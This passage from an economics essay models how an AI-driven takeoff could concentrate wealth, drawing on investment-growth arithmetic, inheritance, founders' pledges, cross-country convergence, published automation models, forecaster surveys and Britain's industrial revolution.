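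An investment that either doubles or halves each year, with equal chances, gains 25 percent a year on average. But someone who invests everything typically sees no growth, because one doubling and one halving cancel out. Someone who invests half of their wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash multiplies their wealth by 1.5 in a good year and 0.75 in a bad one. One of each multiplies it by 1.125 over two years, which is growth of 6.1 percent a year. Half is the Kelly amount here, the share that gives the fastest typical growth. Investing only a tenth gives 2.2 percent a year. After 50 years, the typical person who invests half has 19 times as much as the typical person who invests everything.

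Trammell cites a result that if everyone saves the same fraction and has the same opportunities, people who invest approximately by the Kelly rule will almost certainly own nearly everything after a long enough time. If the rich instead have better opportunities, the future owners will come from among those who were already richest when the takeoff began.

Careful investors can take a long time to become the richest, especially when people make separate bets. If 1,000 people each put everything into a different investment of this kind, about one of them will have ten good years in a row and become 1,024 times richer. A Kelly investor with the same luck would become only 58 times richer. The richest people after a decade would therefore be mostly lucky, reckless investors. Over a century or more, careful ones would probably replace them.

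### How quickly top shares can change

Random growth takes a long time to change the shape of the distribution. In *The Dynamics of Inequality*, Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016) calculated how long this takes for income, and their argument applies equally to wealth. If working lives last 30 years, the distribution as a whole takes about 20 years to get halfway through its adjustment to a change. The top adjusts more slowly, so measures that give more weight to high incomes take 40 to 100 years to get halfway.

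One of their cases, which goes back to the economist Josef Steindl, works like the simple model of Moll and colleagues. Fortunes grow steadily until their owners lose them. Suppose the growth rate suddenly rises. The largest existing fortunes all increase by the same proportion, so their relative sizes don't change. The new, more unequal pattern appears first among people who have started again since the change, and it moves up the distribution as they get richer. With a p of 4.5 percent, it takes 102 years to reach the top 1 percent. The top 1 percent's total share of wealth starts to rise much sooner, but the division of wealth within that group doesn't change until the new pattern reaches it.

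American incomes changed far faster than this. Tail inequality, which Gabaix and colleagues measure by comparing the top 0.1 percent with the top 1 percent, rose from 0.39 in 1973 to 0.66 in 2012. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot explain such a fast change. Faster economic growth would not shorten the model's delay, which depends on how often people lose their fortunes and start again.

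Gabaix and colleagues find that two things can make tail inequality change quickly. One is a group of people, such as successful founders, whose incomes or fortunes grow much faster than everyone else's for a while. The other is growth that rises with wealth itself. For example, if everyone's wealth, measured relative to some basic amount, is raised to the power 1.1, tail inequality immediately rises by a tenth. A fortune of 100 times the basic amount becomes 158 times, a gain of 58 percent, while a fortune of 10,000 times becomes 25,000 times, a gain of 150 percent.

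In a takeoff, new AI companies could easily create some very fast-growing fortunes, and rising share prices could easily increase the largest fortunes by the greatest percentage. So the slow adjustment in the standard model is a poor reason to expect a takeoff to leave the top of the wealth distribution unchanged for decades.

### Ten years in the example economy

After company shares triple in price, the richest household has 500 and the other 99 together have 700, so the richest holds 41.7 percent of all wealth. Suppose wages then disappear and every household earns a return of 30 percent a year, including price gains. The richest saves 90 percent of its return and the others save 70 percent, so its wealth grows by 27 percent a year and theirs by 21 percent. After ten years, it has about 5,460 and they have about 4,710. Its share of all wealth passes half in the seventh year and reaches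 about 54 percent by the end of the tenth.

The result is the same if everyone saves 75 percent of their returns, but the richest household earns a 36 percent return and the others earn 28 percent. The table shows how much the result depends on the gap when the other households' wealth grows by 21 percent a year.

| Yearly growth of the richest household's wealth | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
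|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 22% | 43.7% | 45.7% | 47.8% |
| 24% | 47.7% | 53.8% | 59.8% |
| 27% | 53.7% | 65.3% | 75.3% |

If part of the initial rise in share prices proved temporary and the household started from 36.7 percent, the 6-point gap in growth rates would bring it to 48 percent after ten years. The gap therefore matters about as much as whether the rise in share prices lasts.

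The six-point gap is an illustration, not an estimate. The 49 households in the middle own 97 percent of the wealth that the richest household does not, so the gap that matters is between the very rich and the fairly rich. These groups have similar access to advice and public markets, and the Norwegian gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is weak evidence about them. A gap of 1 to 3 points might be more realistic at ordinary returns. At returns of 30 percent, though, a modest difference in saving is enough to produce a six-point gap.

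The calculation also follows one household, whereas published top shares count whoever is richest at the time. If some middle households founded successful companies and overtook the household that started out richest, the top 1 percent's share would be higher than that household's share.

### Could AI make returns more equal?

Cheap AI advice might remove much of the difference in returns. A small saver with a good AI adviser could move money to the best deposit account, refinance expensive debt and avoid selling in a panic. People in the Norwegian data seem to make mistakes in decisions like these. Index funds already give small savers the average return of public companies at low cost. Trammell accepts that AI might also open private markets to ordinary investors, by pooling small savings or by making it easier to value companies whose main asset is their technology.

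The case is strongest for public markets. If everyone's AI has the same information, nobody can beat the market for long through skill, and the rich lose whatever advantage they had from hiring good managers. The case is weaker for private companies, which can choose their investors and may prefer a few large ones however well informed the small ones are. Larger investors could also pay for more computing power to find good investments first. Trammell thinks better financial technology would tend to narrow the gap while the growing importance of private companies would tend to widen it, and that the gap is unlikely to close completely.

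Even if all households earned the same return, they would save different amounts, and those without wages would have little choice about how much they save. After the rise in share prices, an average household in the bottom half of the example owns 0.42. At a 30 percent return, it would earn 0.13 a year, far less than the 0.6 it used to earn in wages. If it kept spending 0.6 a year, it would run out of money within a year, even with good investment advice. It would need wealth of 2 to keep spending 0.6 a year from returns alone, and 6.7 for its wealth to also grow by 21 percent a year.

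## Judging whether those who start poor could still catch up

Most people who start with nothing acquire assets by saving part of their pay. In the example economy, a household in the bottom half that saves a tenth of its wage, 0.06 a year, and reinvests everything at 6.7 percent will have about 11 after 40 years, nearly twice the average fortune. If wages stop after ten years, the same household will have only 0.8, enough for about a year and a half of its spending.

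Early saving would count for much more than late saving. Before the takeoff, saving 0.06 buys one ten-thousandth of all wealth. After the ten years of growth projected earlier, the same saving would buy a share only one-seventeenth as large, even if wages stayed at 0.6. Trammell therefore advises anyone who cares about their place in the future distribution of wealth to start accumulating it as soon as possible.

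### How wages pass wealth between generations

Economists study this kind of saving with overlapping-generations models, in which people are young for one period and old for the next. The young work and save part of their pay, and when they are old they own the machines their savings bought. Each generation therefore starts with only its labour and ends up owning the capital stock, which raises the wages of the next generation.

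*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models what happens if machines can do the work of the young, who are unskilled and invest their savings in machines and in their own training. When machines suddenly become ten times as productive, the unskilled wage falls from 5.10 to 2.53. The young save half their pay, so their saving also falls by about half. The next generation then works with fewer machines and fewer skills, which lowers its pay further. People who are already old when the machines improve gain a great deal, but every later generation is worse off than if the machines had not improved. This happens even though the model assumes that skilled work keeps its value. Under full automation, training would also stop raising pay.

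Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, find a similar result when software lasts longer, because old code then competes with the people who write new code. If the young save 20 percent of their income, wages eventually fall by 25 percent and national income, after an initial boom, ends up 4 percent lower. If they save 85 percent, which few workers could do, wages fall by only 2 percent and later generations are better off because their savings earn more.

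Neither model produces a takeoff, because the old spend everything they have and all new investment has to come from wages. Benzell and colleagues note that the trap would disappear if parents cared about their descendants as they do about themselves, since higher returns would then make families save more. They consider the evidence against such altruism very strong. But the economy could grow without workers' savings if some rich owners reinvested their returns, as in Edhan and Hellman's breakaway. The new machines would then belong to families that already owned some.

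Trammell thinks a household without pay could only hope to catch up by taking large risks, though it would probably lose everything. After company shares triple in price, the bottom 50 households own 21 between them, and the average household in the whole economy owns 12. With fair bets, fewer than two of the 50 could expect to reach that average.

### Starting a company

Founders can get around this limit because they exchange an idea and years of work for shares they could never have bought. They also displace people who are already rich. *A Schumpeterian Model of Top Income Inequality* (Jones and Kim, 2018) models successful entrepreneurs' incomes as growing exponentially until someone else's innovation makes their product obsolete. The arithmetic is much like that of the earlier Pareto tail, with displacement replacing the loss of a fortune. If incomes grow 3 percent a year and the yearly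 chance of displacement is 6 percent, tail inequality is 0.5 and the top 1 percent receive 10 percent of income. If established firms learn to block newcomers and the chance falls to 4 percent, tail inequality is 0.75 and the top 1 percent receive 32 percent.

Jones and Kim built the model for labour income, including some business profits, but extending it to wealth seems reasonable for fortunes that consist mostly of one company. Digitopoly's *Creative Destruction and Inequality* (2016) adds that newcomers displace the people at the top only if established firms don't buy the newcomers out first.

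Many of the largest fortunes still come from founding companies. The Swiss bank UBS (2026) counts 2,301 self-made billionaires, 242 more than a year earlier, and they hold over two-thirds of all billionaire wealth. "Self-made" means only that they did not inherit the fortune, and many may have started out comfortable.

Full automation would weaken a founder's bargaining position. Suppose a venture needs an investment of 1 and will be worth 3 on average. An investor who needs the founder might let them keep half the company. If an AI system could do the founder's work for 0.1, the investor would have no reason to give a person more than 0.1.

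The optimistic view is that cheap AI helps small founders. Someone who could never have paid programmers, lawyers and designers can now get much of their work done for very little, without selling most of the company to investors. Benzell and colleagues offer some support for this view, finding that weak intellectual property protection for AI lets more small firms enter and makes markets less concentrated. But firms in their model keep entering until none makes a profit, so a founder would own a business but not get rich from it. To get rich, a founder needs something that rivals cannot copy, and cheap AI makes most things easier to copy. The optimistic view is more convincing for the years when AI still needs a person with good judgement or local knowledge to direct it.

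### Inheritance when nobody earns

If neither work nor founding a company brings in wealth, a person's position depends on their parents. Trammell reduces this dependence to two numbers, the parents' wealth per child and the fraction of it they pass on. A couple with 200 units of wealth who pass on 80 percent to two children leave each of them 80. If they pass on only 40 percent, or have four children instead of two, each child gets 40. Parents also pass on knowledge, culture and genes, but these would no longer help their children earn more.

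Inheritance is already growing quickly at the top. UBS counts 1,001 billionaires whose fortunes go back more than one generation, up 16 percent in a year, while the number of self-made billionaires rose 12 percent. A year earlier, 91 heirs became billionaires with a combined $298 billion (Cyprus Mail, 2025), as did 196 self-made people with a combined $386.5 billion (UBS, 2025). The new heirs were richer on average, with $3.3 billion each compared with $2.0 billion for the new self-made billionaires.

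Longer lives would delay inheritance. A child born when their parents are 30 inherits at 60 if the parents live to 90, and at 90 if they live to 120. Trammell points out that people could then be many times richer in their last decades than in the rest of their lives, unless their parents gave them money much earlier. He thinks parents might do this, because their children would have no other way to get any.

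Trusts would make fortunes last longer by stopping heirs from spending the capital. Landed families once used an even stronger device, the fee tail, which most Western countries abolished one to two centuries ago. Trammell suggests that AI could bring back something similar, because an AI agent may be easier to commit to a fixed policy than a person is.

US law generally requires charitable foundations, unlike trusts, to pay out 5 percent of their assets a year. At a return of 6.7 percent, a foundation that pays the minimum grows by 1.7 percent a year. At a return of 30 percent, it grows by 25 percent, while most households' wealth grows by 21 percent in the earlier projection. The foundation would have to pay out 9 percent a year to grow no faster than those households.

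Some foundations already pay that much. The Institute for Policy Studies, in *Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), looked at 44 foundations belonging to early signers of the Giving Pledge, a promise to give at least half of one's wealth to charity. Their median payout in 2023 was 9.2 percent. Elon Musk's foundation gave away about $400 million in 2025, only 2.5 percent of its $16 billion in assets, and most of it went to another Musk nonprofit, as Tronco (2026) reports in *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week*. (The law lets a foundation make up a shortfall the following year.)

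### What breaks fortunes up

Dividing a fortune among heirs shrinks it more slowly than it seems to, because heirs marry and combine their inheritances. If every rich couple has two children who marry equally rich people, the next generation of couples is as rich as the last. With three children per couple, each new couple has a third less, a reduction of about 1.4 percent a year over a 30-year generation. That could offset a small difference in returns. But a takeoff would speed up the growth of fortunes without making births and deaths more frequent. In the ten-year projection, the richest household's wealth grows by 27 percent a year and everyone else's by 21 percent. At those rates, the richest household's wealth relative to everyone else's would more than quadruple in 30 years, and the couple would need more than eight children to offset this.

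The richest household would also have trouble spending enough to stop its share of wealth from rising. After the rise in share prices, it has 500 and earns 150 a year at a 30 percent return, more than the whole economy earned before the takeoff. To keep its share from rising, it would have to spend 45 a year, or 75 times what each household used to earn in wages. A divorce would do more, since it would immediately halve the largest fortune, but it would create two very rich households and give no wealth to anyone else.

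Bad luck is the one force that a takeoff might strengthen, because companies could become obsolete faster. Families can avoid most of this risk by spreading their money across many companies. Those that don't could become much poorer, but their losses would not move anyone up from the bottom.

The Giving Pledge offers some evidence of how long large fortunes last, even when their owners have promised to give most of them away. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires in 2025, and their combined wealth had grown by 283 percent, or about 9.4 percent a year. That growth rate overstates how well the whole group did because it leaves out those who fell below a billion dollars. Share prices also rose strongly in those years, and fifteen years is too short to say much about dynasties.

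### Whether the new rich will give it away

Large gifts could change the distribution faster than any of these forces. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 listing price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the pledges are not legally binding, that the founders have not yet decided when to give, how much or to whom, and that they may have to wait up to a year to sell their shares.

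The amounts paid so far are small by comparison. Anthropic has put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion soon after the listing, into a fund that it owns, but has announced no timetable for distributing the money. It has also promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 has gone to four recipients. Early investors Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz may have taken the largest completed step by moving their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

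Earlier pledges are a reason for caution. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, which favours higher taxes on wealth, Laura and John Arnold are the only living couple among the original signers to have fulfilled the Giving Pledge, and only 8 of the 22 signers who have died did so. George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76 percent of his fortune, according to Fortune (2026). Someone whose fortune grows by 27 percent a year can give away a tenth of it every year and still get about 14 percent richer annually.

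Who receives the money matters as much as how much people give. Suppose the richest household in the example gives 400 of its 500 to a foundation that it runs. Its share of household wealth falls from 41.7 to 12.5 percent, but it controls as much as before. If it gives the 400 in shares to the bottom half instead, those households own 35 percent of everything. About 80 percent of what the original signers have given went to private foundations. Musk's promise of two SpaceX shares for every American child would spread ownership. CNA's *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every American child* (2026) values the promise at $18 billion, which is only about $250 per child and little more than 1 percent of his fortune when SpaceX listed.

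Founders can also give away wealth while keeping power. Anthropic's founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each could give away 98 percent of their shares and still help decide how to cast those votes, as Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

### Why poor countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell's explanation is that they have plenty of labour but use it badly, so they can grow by importing existing equipment and methods, while rich countries have to wait for new technology. Suppose a poor country has a tenth as much capital per person as a rich one, the same technology and a capital share of 40 percent. A Cobb–Douglas production function then puts its income per person at 40 percent of the rich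 country's. An extra machine earns four times as much there, because so many workers lack one, which gives investors a strong reason to build in the poor country.

If machines need no workers, an extra machine earns the same in both places and that reason disappears. The poor country's income per person is then 10 percent of the rich country's, in line with its capital, and it stays at that level if both save at the same rate. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz made this argument in 2021, according to Trammell, who accepts it.

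The gap could start to widen before automation is complete. A machine that costs $5 an hour to run can profitably replace a worker who earns $20 an hour, but not one who earns $2. In a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, which Benzell and colleagues describe, countries with high wages therefore adopt such machines first. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. It finds that better preparation and access to technology would narrow the difference but probably not close it.

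Factories that need no workers could still be built in poor countries with cheap land and plenty of sun. That would raise output there, but most of the income would go to the factories' owners, who might live elsewhere. Local people would receive rent for land and resources, plus whatever taxes their government could collect. Trammell puts natural resources at about 5 percent of world income, so even owning all of them would not make the poorest countries rich. And foreigners own much of the natural resources in these countries, including about half of South Africa's.

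Inequality among all people would rise more than inequality within any one country. If a second country has 100 households, a tenth of the example economy's capital and the same division of ownership, it receives 28 percent of the two countries' combined income while people still work. Its poorer half, a quarter of all the households, receives 9 percent. Once all income goes to capital, the second country receives 9 percent and its poorer half about 0.2 percent. Real poor countries also have worse technology and institutions, so their share would start lower and fall less. But they would also lose their main way of closing the gap. If the second country's wealth per household had grown 3 percent a year faster than the first's, the tenfold gap would have shrunk to about 2.3-fold in 50 years.

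## Comparing the results with published models and forecasts

The example economy treats the 49 households in the middle as identical, so its results cannot be compared directly with other estimates. But the same steps can be applied to the US wealth distribution given earlier, in which the richest 1 percent hold 32.5 percent of wealth and the richest 10 percent hold 68.9 percent. If company shares tripled in price and other assets kept their value, those figures would rise to 40 and 76 percent. If the top 1 percent's wealth then grew by 27 percent a year for ten years and everyone else's grew by 21 percent a year, the top 1 percent would own 52 percent of wealth and the top 10 percent would own 81 percent.

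Most studies of AI and inequality estimate income rather than wealth. The few that cover wealth use different measures and mostly assume much slower growth, so they provide a check on only parts of this estimate.

### Narrower wage gaps, wider wealth gaps

*AI Adoption and Inequality*, a 2025 IMF working paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, uses a survey of 28,588 British employees between 2016 and 2020. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income have jobs in which AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile. High earners also own the most wealth, and they keep more of it in assets such as shares, which gain when capital earns more. AI could therefore cut their pay while raising their investment income.

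To find the net effect, they adapt Moll and colleagues' model of automation to Britain. They assume that AI raises the capital share by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, the same increase they attribute to the automation of routine work between 1980 and 2014. In the basic version, firms automate every task that machines can do. In a second version, AI replaces part of some workers' work but also makes them more productive. In a third, firms decide how much AI to adopt. Changes in the capital share and the Gini coefficients are in percentage points.

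| | Capital share | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine automation | +5.5 | +2.1 | +6.9 | +9.6% |
| AI, basic version | +5.5 | −1.7 | +7.2 | +10.6% |
| AI that also helps workers | +5.5 | −0.2 | +7.2 | +10.6% |
| AI, firms choose how much | +10.2 | −3.9 | +13.7 | +20.7% |

In the first three rows, the wealth Gini rises by about 7 points whether wage gaps widen, narrow or hardly change. This suggests that wealth inequality depends much more on how far the capital share rises than on whose jobs AI replaces.

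The third version of the AI model shows why firms' choices matter. Tasks differ in complexity. A worker needs the same time for any of them, but a machine needs more capital for a complex task than for a simple one. Firms automate tasks up to the point where capital and labour cost the same:

**most complex task automated = (w / R)^(1/λ)**

Here w is the cost of labour, R is the cost of capital and λ measures how steeply capital needs rise with complexity. Rockall and colleagues set λ at 3, so a firm that pays twice the wage automates tasks up to 26 percent more complex. Firms can also pay for AI that reduces the capital a task needs. The exponent then becomes (1 + β)/λ, where β is larger in occupations better suited to AI. If β is 0.5, doubling the wage raises the complexity limit by 41 percent instead of 26.

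Replacing expensive workers saves the most money, and AI is best at the tasks they do. Firms therefore adopt more AI than they did earlier automation, even though the model assumes the same 80 percent fall in price for both. The capital share rises by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for earlier automation. Because households supply only a limited amount of extra capital, the return on capital also rises, and most of the gain goes to people who already own a lot of it.

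In both the basic version and the version with choice, the wealth Gini rises by about 1.3 points for each point added to the capital share. So choice enlarges the effect almost entirely by raising the capital share. That ratio could not hold in a takeoff, because raising the capital share from 40 to 68 percent would add 37 points to the wealth Gini and push the US figure from 0.83 to above 1, which is impossible.

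The model's economy is also far from a takeoff. Even when firms choose, output is only a fifth higher after 34 years, or about half a percentage point of extra growth a year. As in Moll and colleagues' model, the full change in inequality appears only once the economy has adjusted. The survey sample leaves out entrepreneurs and the self-employed, so it provides little evidence about the founders who might gain the most.

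### Why inequality might peak and then fall

Growiec and colleagues explain why inequality might not rise steadily, though they give no numerical forecast. They divide income among physical capital, human thinking and AI software. Physical capital, which includes chips and robots, needs instructions from people or AI to produce anything.

In the first scenario, AI remains a tool that people have to direct. AI companies' share of income rises for a while, but human thinking is still scarce, so this share later falls towards zero and inequality returns to roughly its old level. In the second scenario, AI does some essential tasks alone, and workers move to the remaining ones, where the Baumol effect keeps their pay high. Output grows more than in the first scenario and inequality may stay high for longer, but it eventually falls back too.

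In the third scenario, AI can do every essential task, and the share of income going to human work falls to zero. The share going to AI software also falls to zero, because software is easy to copy onto any suitable hardware and hardware becomes the scarce input. Nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital.

Inequality may temporarily rise above its final level because fewer people own AI companies than own other capital. Suppose the richest household in the example owns 60 percent of AI companies and a third of all other capital. If AI companies at their peak receive 40 percent of all income, other capital receives 50 percent, and wages make up the remaining 10 percent, the household's share of income rises from 14 percent before the takeoff to 41 percent. Once all income goes to physical capital, the household's share falls to 33 percent.

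That fall depends on each kind of asset staying as unequally owned as it is now, which seems unlikely in a takeoff. Suppose the peak lasts ten years, physical capital grows by 30 percent a year and everyone saves the same fraction of their income. By the end, 93 percent of physical capital is new, and the richest household has bought 41 percent of that new capital. It then owns about 40 percent of all physical capital, so its share of income hardly falls when AI companies' profits fall. If physical capital grew by only 2 percent a year, the household would own 35 percent. Fast growth could therefore turn a temporary peak in income inequality into a lasting rise in wealth inequality.

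### When households cannot insure their wages

Wage risk can also change how much wealth people build up. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households that move between skilled and unskilled work and have no insurance against a fall in pay, so they save as protection. Firms choose how much to automate. The paper compares the economy's long-run state with and without automation, in two scenarios that are deliberately far apart.

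In the adverse scenario, AI replaces much unskilled work, makes it harder for unskilled people to become skilled and quickly makes existing equipment obsolete. Total household wealth is 20 percent lower than without automation, and consumption is 51 percent lower. In the productivity-led scenario, AI raises output more, replaces less unskilled work and makes little equipment obsolete. Wealth is 63 percent higher and consumption 18 percent higher.

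Even the better scenario leaves some people worse off. The share of households with little wealth, meaning less than about half of what the average household would have without automation, falls from 33 to 20 percent. But unskilled households in this group have 9 percent less wealth and consume 17 percent less than such households would without automation, because they own too little to make up for lower wages.

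The fall in total wealth depends heavily on how AI affects people's chances of becoming skilled. If AI had no effect on those chances and firms automated just as much, total wealth would be 6 percent higher than without automation instead of 20 percent lower, though consumption would still be 29 percent lower. Bayraktar has no data to establish how AI affects those chances and presents both scenarios as illustrations.

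The model is much less useful for studying the very rich. In the adverse scenario, the wealthiest 31 percent of households own 61 percent of wealth, while in the United States the richest 10 percent own more than that. All households in the model earn the same return, and a unit of capital always costs the same, so nobody can get rich by founding a company or owning shares that rise in price.

Ownership of AI profits also has little effect in the adverse scenario. Raising the share that goes to domestic households from zero to 60 percent adds only 3 percent to total wealth. But this change only shifts profits from foreign to domestic owners, and the model distributes the domestic share in proportion to wealth, so it cannot show what happens if a few families own the AI companies. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), by contrast, keeping AI profits at home makes household wealth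 more unequal because the profits go to those who already own capital.

The return on capital rises in the IMF model but falls in both of Bayraktar's scenarios, from 13.8 percent to about 10.6 percent in the better one and 0.1 percent in the worse one. In the better scenario, capital grows so much that each unit earns less. In the worse one, faster obsolescence uses up almost everything that capital earns. Both returns are far below the 30 percent in the ten-year projection, which requires machines to stay scarce while their output grows very quickly.

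### What economists and forecasters expect

The best available forecasts of wealth shares come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents first gave overall forecasts for the US economy, then separate forecasts for scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches their current cost and reliability.

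In the data the survey used, the richest 10 percent of households owned 71.2 percent of US wealth in 2023. The table gives each group's median forecasts.

| | Top 10 percent's share in 2050, overall forecast | Top 10 percent's share in 2050, rapid AI | Yearly growth in 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 75% | 80% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 75% | 80% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 74.5% | 75% | 4.0% |
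| General public | 75% | 80% | 4.5% |

Economists expected the top 10 percent's share of wealth to reach 75 percent as early as 2030 if AI progressed rapidly. The country's top 10 percent last held 80 percent in 1939. Their wealth would have to grow only about 1.8 percent a year faster than everyone else's for them to hold that share again by 2050.

The groups that expect faster growth do not consistently expect more inequality. In the rapid scenario, superforecasters expect faster growth than economists do, but hardly any extra concentration of wealth. AI experts expect still faster growth, but the same wealth share as economists do. This fits the earlier result that growth alone does not change wealth shares.

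In their forecasts for the rapid scenario, economists also assume that people keep working. They expect 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from about 62 percent, and labour to receive 45 percent of output, down from 55. That is about the same shift towards capital as in the IMF model when firms choose how much AI to adopt. But the economists' forecast that the top 10 percent's share of wealth will rise by 8.8 points implies a smaller increase in wealth inequality than in the IMF model. In the US distribution, tripling stock prices raises this top share by 7.5 points and the Gini by about 5. At that ratio, an 8.8-point rise corresponds to a Gini increase of around 6 points, less than half the 13.7 points in the IMF model.

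Part of the difference may be that wealth adjusts slowly and 2050 is too early to see the full effect. Economists also mentioned taxes and redistribution when explaining their forecasts, while the IMF figures assume no new policy.

The top 10 percent's share of wealth is a poor measure of a takeoff because much of the change may happen within that group. In the estimate based on US data, the top 1 percent's share grows by 12 percentage points in the ten years after the rise in share prices, while the top 10 percent's share grows by only 5. A forecast that the top 10 percent will own 80 percent of all wealth is consistent with the top 1 percent owning either a third of all wealth or half.

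### Why 3.5 percent growth is not a takeoff

Summaries of the survey give two figures for growth in the rapid scenario. The economists' median is 3.5 percent, and the figure for the experts as a whole, which is still in the Forecasting Research Institute's abstract of May 2026, is about 4 percent. Either would be fast for a rich country today, but US growth averaged 4.06 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, although the population was also growing faster then.

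The survey's wealth forecasts are for an economy with very capable AI but no takeoff. No group's median growth forecast comes close to 30 percent a year. Growth in the rapid scenario would make the economy 25 percent larger by 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. An economy growing at 30 percent a year expands by that much in about ten months.

Economists gave several reasons for expecting so little growth from such capable AI. Businesses took decades to make full use of electricity and computers, and power plants and data centres take years to build. The scenario specifies what AI can do but not how much people use it, and respondents were told that regulation and social norms could delay its use. These are good reasons to expect a slow start, but they are less convincing for 2050, twenty years after AI passes most human abilities in the scenario.

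Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, reach a very different figure. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year, enough to double in five years. The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast, and the model covers jobs and output but not who owns the wealth. Still, the difference shows how much depends on how AI's abilities translate into economic growth.

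Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent. AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed, especially in research and software, so both figures now look too low. But the scenario also requires robots that can work in almost any home or factory, so progress in research and software is not enough to reach it.

A higher probability would change the economists' wealth forecast surprisingly little. Their overall forecast of 75 percent, with a 14 percent chance of a scenario in which they expect 80, implies an average of about 74 percent in the other scenarios. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50 percent would increase the overall forecast only to 77. (Medians do not average exactly, but the error should be small here.)

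A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) similarly attributes only 5.2 percent of the variance in forecasts to differences between the scenarios. Forecasters disagree mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy. Evidence that firms were using AI to replace whole categories of work, and growing much faster as a result, should therefore change these forecasts more than another improvement in AI's abilities.

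### The results side by side

The table lists the takeoff estimate alongside the published results. Changes in the Gini cannot be compared directly with top shares. The models compare economies that have fully adjusted, so their results have no firm date.

| Source | Automation assumed | Result for wealth | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff estimate on US data | Wages end; 30% returns for ten years | Top 10 percent: 69% to 81%; top 1 percent: 32.5% to 52% | Share prices triple, then the top 1 percent's wealth grows 6 points a year faster |
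| Rockall and colleagues, basic version | Capital share up 5.5 points | Gini up 7.2 points | Capital earns more, and the rich own most of it |
| Rockall and colleagues, firms choose | Capital share up 10.2 points | Gini up 13.7 points | Firms save most by replacing expensive workers |
| Growiec and colleagues | AI does all essential tasks | No figure; ownership of each asset stays as unequal as now | Income inequality may peak while AI companies earn the most |
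| Bayraktar, adverse | AI replaces much unskilled work | Total wealth down 20%; no top share | Obsolete equipment and fewer chances to become skilled |
| Bayraktar, productivity-led | AI replaces less unskilled work | Total wealth up 63%; no top share | Higher productivity and little obsolescence |
| Forecasting Research Institute, economists | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | Top 10 percent: 71% to 80% by 2050 | Slow adoption, and people keep working |
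| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | Top 10 percent: 71% to 75% by 2050 | Almost no extra effect from rapid AI |

The published results support the direction of the takeoff estimate better than its size. The estimate assumes that the top 1 percent's wealth grows six percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. None of the published results tests this assumption, because none estimates wealth when returns are near 30 percent. If the gap were two points, the top 1 percent would own 44 percent of US wealth after ten years instead of 52, and the top 10 percent would own 78 percent instead of 81.

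## Checking the estimate against past periods of fast growth

No large economy has grown by 30 percent a year for a decade, so past periods of growth can test only one part of the takeoff estimate, the assumption that the wealth of the top 1 percent would grow a good deal faster than everyone else's.

Most of the early evidence comes from records of what people left when they died. To estimate wealth among the living, historians weight each estate by how rare death was at the owner's age. If 1 in 50 people aged 60 died in a given year, each estate left by a 60-year-old stands for 50 living people that age.

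### Britain, 1780 to 1870

Britain's industrial revolution is the usual example of machines enriching their owners long before they enriched workers. Allen (2009) calls the delay *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46 percent while the average real wage rose 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent.

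Growth was slow by modern standards, at 46 percent in 60 years, or 0.6 percent a year. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would grow as much in 17 months. But income shifted towards owners on a scale that would matter in a takeoff. Profits rose from about 20 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent in the middle of the nineteenth, and the gross return on capital doubled from about 10 percent to over 20 percent.

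In Allen's model, the pause happened because investment did not keep up with technology. New methods let each worker use more equipment, housing and transport, but these took decades to build, and labour was a very poor substitute for them, with an elasticity of substitution that Allen puts at about 0.2 in 1810. Between 1800 and 1830, the productive capacity of each worker grew by about 1.3 percent a year and capital per worker by less than 0.4 percent, so capital became about a quarter scarcer relative to what workers could have used. At an elasticity of 0.2, that would triple the ratio of profits to wages, which is somewhat more than the actual increase.

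Workers saved almost nothing, so landlords and capitalists paid for nearly all the new investment. Profits were high because capital was scarce, and those profits financed more capital. Once capital was no longer scarce, wages rose in line with output. Under full automation, wages would not rise this way, because owners could keep building machines without needing more workers.

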